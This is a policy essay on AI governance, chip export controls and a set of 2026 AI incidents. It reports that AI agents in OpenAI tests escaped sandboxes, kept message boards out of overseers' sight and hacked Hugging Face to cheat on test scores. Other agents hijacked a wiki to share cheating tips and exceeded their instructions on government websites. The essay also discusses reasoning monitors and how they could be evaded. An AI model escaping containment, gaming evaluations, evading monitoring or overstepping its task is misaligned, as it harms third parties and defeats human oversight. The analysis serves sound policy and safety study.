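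After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Such an agreement could reduce the risk of accidental war, but it does not cover what companies do with their models. On the same trip, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

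Wider agreements have the same weakness. The September meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina ended with a consensus statement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), but such statements are political and create no legal duties. Yicai reports that the trade discussions covered intellectual property, standards and supply chains, and that China argued there for making the United Nations the main channel for international AI standards. That channel is unlikely to produce binding limits soon because the U.S. government opposes global rules.

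The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is written as a binding treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limits on training frontier models. China took no part in negotiating it. Britain is planning a separate agreement, the Manchester Compact, which will add little to the Seoul promises unless it gives someone the right to check whether countries and companies comply.

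Reach across borders therefore rates as partial on the checklist. The EU and South Korea can apply their rules to foreign companies that serve their markets, but the main international agreements are voluntary. No government can prevent a reckless open-weight release in another country that permits it.

### Chips as a means of enforcement

Computing power is the most promising thing to control because it is hard to hide. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the data centres that hold them use a great deal of electricity. A handful of companies design and make the best chips. A code of conduct for algorithms would be almost impossible to check from abroad.

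An agreement to limit dangerous training could use this in four steps:

1. Each country registers its large data centres and the chips in them.
2. Cloud companies identify their customers and report very large training runs.
3. Inspectors check the registers, perhaps with help from chips that can confirm their own location.
4. Suppliers stop selling to anyone who refuses inspection or breaks the agreed limits.

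No such system exists between the United States and China. The American export controls that began in 2022 are instead meant to preserve America's lead. Under current policy, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy, with a licence, is the second-tier H200, and a developer does not get better chips by being careful. In the deterrence condition, the penalty is equally likely for careful and reckless companies (p₁ = p₂), so the controls can slow Chinese developers but give them no reason to take precautions.

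Some restricted chips also get past the controls. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report for the research non-profit C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because customs agencies do not always record a shipment's origin and destination in the same way.

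Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's computing power for AI. Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found two Chinese-owned buyers in the United States. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted, but told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place.

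The US government tried to close some of these routes in November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres abroad now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Exporters also need licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. The rule is only weeks old, and its effect will depend largely on whether officials can find out who really owns a customer.

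Even perfect enforcement would buy limited time. Suppose Chinese developers triple their computing power each year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient, so that progress multiplies by nine. If closing every leak halved their computing power without changing either growth rate, it would set them back by

log 2 / log 9 ≈ 0.32 years,

or about four months. The setback would be longer if scarce chips also slowed the search for better algorithms, which is likely because that search needs experiments.

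The controls could also weaken themselves over time. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because Chinese companies were building their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Once they catch up, the United States will no longer gain leverage by offering or withholding chips. Tightening the rules just before a summit also strains diplomatic relations. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new restrictions as a test of the improved relations on which the AI dialogue depends.

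### Does restraint hand the lead to rivals?

Trump's main objection to domestic limits is that China would benefit from them. The day after Xi's September visit, Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In November, Bessent argued more specifically that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. If American companies slowed and Chinese ones did not, the most powerful models would come from developers with weak published safeguards and no duty to answer to American officials.

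That argument is strong against a long pause by one country. Chinese developers got poor marks for safety in the Future of Life Institute's index, and China's public rules barely address frontier risks. The lag figures suggest that a year-long American pause would probably leave Chinese developers ahead.

The concern that regulation would shrink the American lead over China is much weaker against most of the measures on the checklist. Incident reports and whistleblower protection take almost no time away from development. A month of testing delays a release, but the delay doesn't build up from one model to the next. If every American model came out a month late, a seven-month lead would fall to six months and stay there. Delays accumulate only when a rule also stops a company from using each new model to build its successor, which is why limits on internal use need international agreement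 more than testing requirements do.

Staying ahead also protects a country less than it seems to. A more capable American model does not stop a Chinese AI agent from escaping, and an American company can cause the same kind of accident. In the race model, a leader has time to be careful, but benefits only if it uses some of that time for precautions. A government unwilling to give up any of its lead therefore gains no safety from it. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) warned that the two countries risked driving humanity "off a cliff".

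*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete. Xiao works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and a Chinese scholar has some interest in a policy that would slow the leading American companies. But American AI executives have asked for much the same thing, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. Each could count the other's missiles by satellite. AI has no equivalent check yet, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing.

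The hardest question is whether China would accept inspections in return for American limits. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. Xi risks little by calling for coordination while Washington refuses to discuss binding rules. If the United States offered matching limits with inspections, Xi's response would show how serious he is, and the offer would not require American companies to slow down first. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

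## Testing the system on the incidents of 2026

Statutes and budgets can show what officials can do, but not how people will behave when, for example, an AI agent breaks into someone else's servers over a weekend. Several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence of how people behave. For each one, it helps to ask who noticed it, how long the authorities took to find out, who had the legal power to act, who actually stopped it, and what changed afterwards.

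### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It left out many of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to see the most the models could do, and it ran the agents in test environments that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give these dates:

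- 12 May: During a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. The agents later turned the service into a message board.
- 26 May: An agent got onto the internet without permission. An internal team saw activity of this kind in late May.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- 4 July: The agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing.
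- 8 July: The agents found a new way onto the internet and built a new board.
- 11 July: They broke into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- 19 July: The agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network. An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the tests.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

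The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Stuck agents looked for answers elsewhere and worked out that Hugging Face might have them. Most already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed the scoring also checked how they had found it, so many of them kept hacking.

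METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, where earlier accounts suggested one or two. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories.

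Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published by Hugging Face, explains that the company uses a language model to separate serious alerts from routine ones, and that this system flagged the intrusion. By 16 July, the company's staff had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement.

### Who knew, and who could act

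The US government learned from OpenAI whose agents they were. OpenAI briefed the government before its public announcement, an anonymous source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so the briefing presumably came nine or ten days after the break-in. By then, eight weeks had passed since an agent first got onto the internet without permission. The European Commission also heard before the public did, if the unsigned online report *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes its official correctly.

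OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell either of them at that stage. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, write that no federal rule requires reports on internal models, and that the incident likely fell below the thresholds in state laws. California's SB 53, for example, treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

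The EU's power to act was less clear. The AI Act's duties may not cover the model that did most of the hacking, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The Commission's enforcement powers also began only on 2 August, two weeks after OpenAI began halting the tests. A European association of small technology companies called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence", Tech Policy Press reports.

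Even with the power to halt tests within days, officials would have acted too late if they had first heard of the problem in mid-July, because the agents needed only three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face. Officials would have needed a report of the near miss in May. If a law had required OpenAI to report it within 15 days, SB 53's normal deadline, they would have known by 10 June, a month before the attack. The report would have helped only if officials had recognised that it was serious. They might still have done nothing, just as OpenAI's own staff let the test continue on 27 June.

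Whether OpenAI was reckless depends on what its decision-makers knew. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, even though another team had seen some of the activity in May. If so, the company was careless but did not knowingly disregard the danger. However, this is OpenAI's own account, and Covino and colleagues mention media reports that people had warned the company about its training methods.

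Outsiders have tried to find out more. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. A coalition of AI policy groups urged the Trump administration to open an independent investigation (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). In early September, Rep. Casar called OpenAI's answers to his questions "insufficient" because the company had not released the agents' logs, according to a letter from his office.

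### The first training pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later stopped reinforcement learning (a training stage in which models improve through trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on 18 August and said the company's largest planned run was still on hold. Most other work continued, and OpenAI stressed in a newsletter that it had not paused all research, training or products.

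The company gave a second reason for the pause. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level, so the promise may have influenced the decision, though nobody outside the company can separate its effect from that of the attack.

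No authority ordered OpenAI's pause. Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would need common safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). But he wrote this under pressure, because the Commission had just gained the power to fine OpenAI. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general had also told the company that it "failed to confirm" that its test environment was isolated (letter on file with the Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

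The most important change was to monitoring. OpenAI now requires automated monitors for every training run or test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and check its actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

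OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors, and says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim about the alert benefits from hindsight, and Fortune points out that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. Still, OpenAI was already using earlier monitors on other work and had not extended them to these tests. Monitoring involves the trade-off in the race model, in which precautions slow a team down.

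### A hijacked wiki and two government websites

Outside researchers found another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts there. According to Fortune, the agents used it to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, though its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

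OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, which refused to say when it arrived. The date matters because the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Next Web also points out that the Code of Practice has deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without doing measurable damage. OpenAI argued that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such behaviour and promised its own framework.

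On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several episodes from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon describes two of them. At the Department of Education, agents found access keys meant for software developers but collected only public information. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, they found freely available information and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which nobody had asked them to do.

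OpenAI warned the agencies, and both said they had found no harm. Separately, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

These episodes were much milder than the July attack, but better isolation of test environments would not have prevented them. They happened on the open internet, where OpenAI had sent the agents to gather information.

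### Why did OpenAI pause again?

Hours after the disclosure about government websites, OpenAI said that it had paused training of its latest models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a different incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), from the less established Radar Digital, dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day pause. If that is right, the pause began around 20 September, five days before the public heard about the websites.

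If Reuters is right, the second pause was a response to another containment failure, weeks after OpenAI had tightened its security. The company resumed training with no internet access for frontier models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. As with the first pause, OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when to start again, and no regulator had to approve the fix.

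### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Like OpenAI, Anthropic disclosed hacking incidents during security tests, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). In early August, Meta revealed that a model it was developing had got onto the internet and hacked another organisation's system. An independent company testing the model had set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

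ABC News notes that Anthropic's and Meta's models already had internet access in these cases, by intention or by mistake, while OpenAI's had to break out of a closed test in the attack on Hugging Face. It is easier to fix a mistake in the settings than to contain a model that finds unknown flaws in the barrier around it.

Meta's case shows a risk of outside testing, which most proposals for better oversight rely on. Each new evaluator is another place from which a dangerous model can escape. AISI also had trouble in August with agents that went beyond their task, so governments cannot assume that public testers will be safer. Any law that gives evaluators access to unreleased models should also set rules for containing those models.

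### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company acting before any known harm. In April, Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. Instead, the company gave a small group of partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences first.

Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their hacking-capable models. It was one of the first such briefings for lawmakers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The committee could ask questions but had no power to approve or block the models.

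In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) calls a safer version of Mythos. An Anthropic manager said the company was "deliberately more conservative" with that launch. Export controls that month still blocked both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the government restored access after weeks of negotiation, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

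By July, CNBC's sources were saying that the administration would decide which companies could use new frontier models early. A White House official denied this and said such decisions "rest entirely with the companies". If the sources were right, a precaution Anthropic had invented in April had become a government power without a vote in Congress.

The restriction could only give the partners more time. On 17 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which CNBC says had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. But a model can match their general performance without matching Mythos at hacking, so the partners may have had time beyond that date. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, saw the Chinese model as a reason not to "bog ourselves down" with rules.

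### Weaknesses in cryptography

In the newest case, OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and private messages, and told the US government. In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

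In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

There is good reason for secrecy here, because banks and governments can take years to replace a cryptographic system, and criminals could use a published attack throughout that time. Publication is safer when nobody depends on the system yet, as with HAWK, a candidate for a future US standard. Anthropic published an attack on HAWK in July, and HAWK's designers withdrew the candidate the next day.

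But the NSA has a conflict of interest as a referee, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and so benefits from knowing about weaknesses that others don't know about. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If two American companies paused, a third could still find the same weakness.

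### Five cases side by side

| Event | Who noticed | When authorities knew | Who had legal power to act | Who stopped it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Law enforcement within five days; the White House probably after nine or ten | Law enforcement and state attorneys general could investigate, but no AI regulator clearly could halt the tests | Hugging Face on its own servers; OpenAI at the source | OpenAI paused some training and extended its monitoring |
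| German wiki, spring | Outside researchers | Unclear, because the Commission will not date OpenAI's report | The AI Office, if the Act covers the models | Unclear | OpenAI promised a disclosure framework |
| US government websites, summer | OpenAI; Transluce reported a further attempt | By 25 September, when OpenAI disclosed the episodes | Law enforcement, if the agents broke computer-crime law | Unclear; the reported hacking attempt failed | OpenAI reviewed the episodes and warned the agencies |
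| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Before any general release | No regulator had to approve a release; the government used export controls on later models | Anthropic withheld it | The White House took a larger role in deciding who gets access |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, by December | OpenAI and Anthropic | Before the public | The NSA reportedly made a request, and no frontier AI law covered the research | The companies restricted access but announced no pause | The companies are adding safeguards |

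OpenAI initiated both training pauses, and no frontier AI law forced anyone to stop anything. The one compulsory measure, the export controls in June, blocked models that had caused no known harm. That same month, OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Those limits restricted who could buy the model but not how OpenAI tested it, and a few weeks later agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI.

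The attack led to legal proposals, including a bill for an AI "kill switch", and the White House accord came days after the second pause. But so far the main changes have been to company procedures, which the companies can reverse.

### People who misuse AI, and agents that act alone

Holding back Mythos protected against misuse by criminals or foreign spies, who could have used the model to break into computers. A developer can reduce that danger by choosing its customers carefully. Covino and colleagues give an earlier example, a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in 2025 that used Anthropic's Claude. Claude carried out most of the operation, but people directed it.

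Nobody directed the attack on Hugging Face. Prosecutors usually have to show that a person intended to break into a computer, a requirement that fits the spying campaign much better than an agent cheating on a test. A ban on selling hacking tools to criminals would not have covered the attack either, because the main model had no customers. Rules on containment, monitoring and liability would have been more relevant, but they would do little about a spy who pays for an ordinary account.

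Precautions against one danger can even increase the other. OpenAI reduced the safeguards on its agents to measure how useful the models might be to attackers, which made it easier for the agents to misbehave. It later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when tested with ChatGPT's ordinary setup and instructions. A test that keeps those protections is safer but may underestimate what a criminal could do after removing them. Tests without them therefore need much stronger containment.

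Safeguards against misuse also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, on its own computers. A government that banned open-weight models to prevent misuse would have to give companies like Hugging Face another way to investigate attacks, such as the approved access that OpenAI gave Hugging Face afterwards.

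### The incidents nobody found

A list of known incidents is a biased sample. The wiki case became public because outsiders found it. In late July, OpenAI said its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face incident. Six weeks later, researchers said the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). These counts measure different things, but the known problem kept growing for two months as new findings came out.

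The agents that people catch may also be the least careful ones. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* discusses models that escaped test environments to report that they had finished their work, which made the escapes easy to see. A model that escaped for another reason might not reveal its escape.

Counting incidents by company would be misleading too. OpenAI dominates the table partly because it investigated, hired outside experts and published a long report. A developer that kept poor records would appear to have fewer incidents. Compulsory reporting will only partly help. California's first summary of incident reports is due in 2027, and the public cannot request the reports themselves, according to CalMatters (2025). Legislators can see them, but possibly with trade secrets removed.

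Successful prevention is even harder to count. If holding back Mythos stopped a criminal group from attacking a hospital, neither the hospital nor Anthropic would know, and the record would look the same as if no group had been planning an attack. Researchers could look for indirect evidence, such as how many of the flaws Mythos found were fixed before rival models could find them, but they would still have to guess how many attacks this prevented.

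### Restraint or luck?

The case for voluntary restraint is serious. Anthropic gave up sales of its best model before anyone was known to have been hurt. OpenAI twice stopped training it badly wanted to do, and says the first pause brought great cost and delay. It also began stopping its tests on the day of the alert, long before a regulator could have held a hearing. Both companies told the government about dangerous discoveries, and none of the known incidents caused a catastrophe.

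The July incident is the main evidence that luck limited the harm. The agents were looking for test answers and did not try to destroy anything. They happened to attack an AI company with good monitoring and staff who knew how to respond. A small hospital might have taken much longer to notice. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data, but OpenAI had not arranged for them to do so. The agents could also read 956 secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool that would have been useful if they had been trying to avoid detection.

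A handful of incidents without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Suppose that each escape had a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster. Five escapes in a row would still all end safely with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

If the risk were one in five, the probability would be 33%. These figures are invented, and the real risk may be far lower, but we cannot distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one with a record this short.

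Restraint explains the Mythos release fairly well, because Anthropic saw the danger and acted first. Luck explains more of what happened at Hugging Face, because OpenAI showed restraint only after the damage. OpenAI's response to the September escape suggests that it had learned something, because this time it stopped training. After the July outage, it had repaired the shared service and gone straight back to testing. But in September a model had still got onto the internet, and the decision to stop was still OpenAI's alone.
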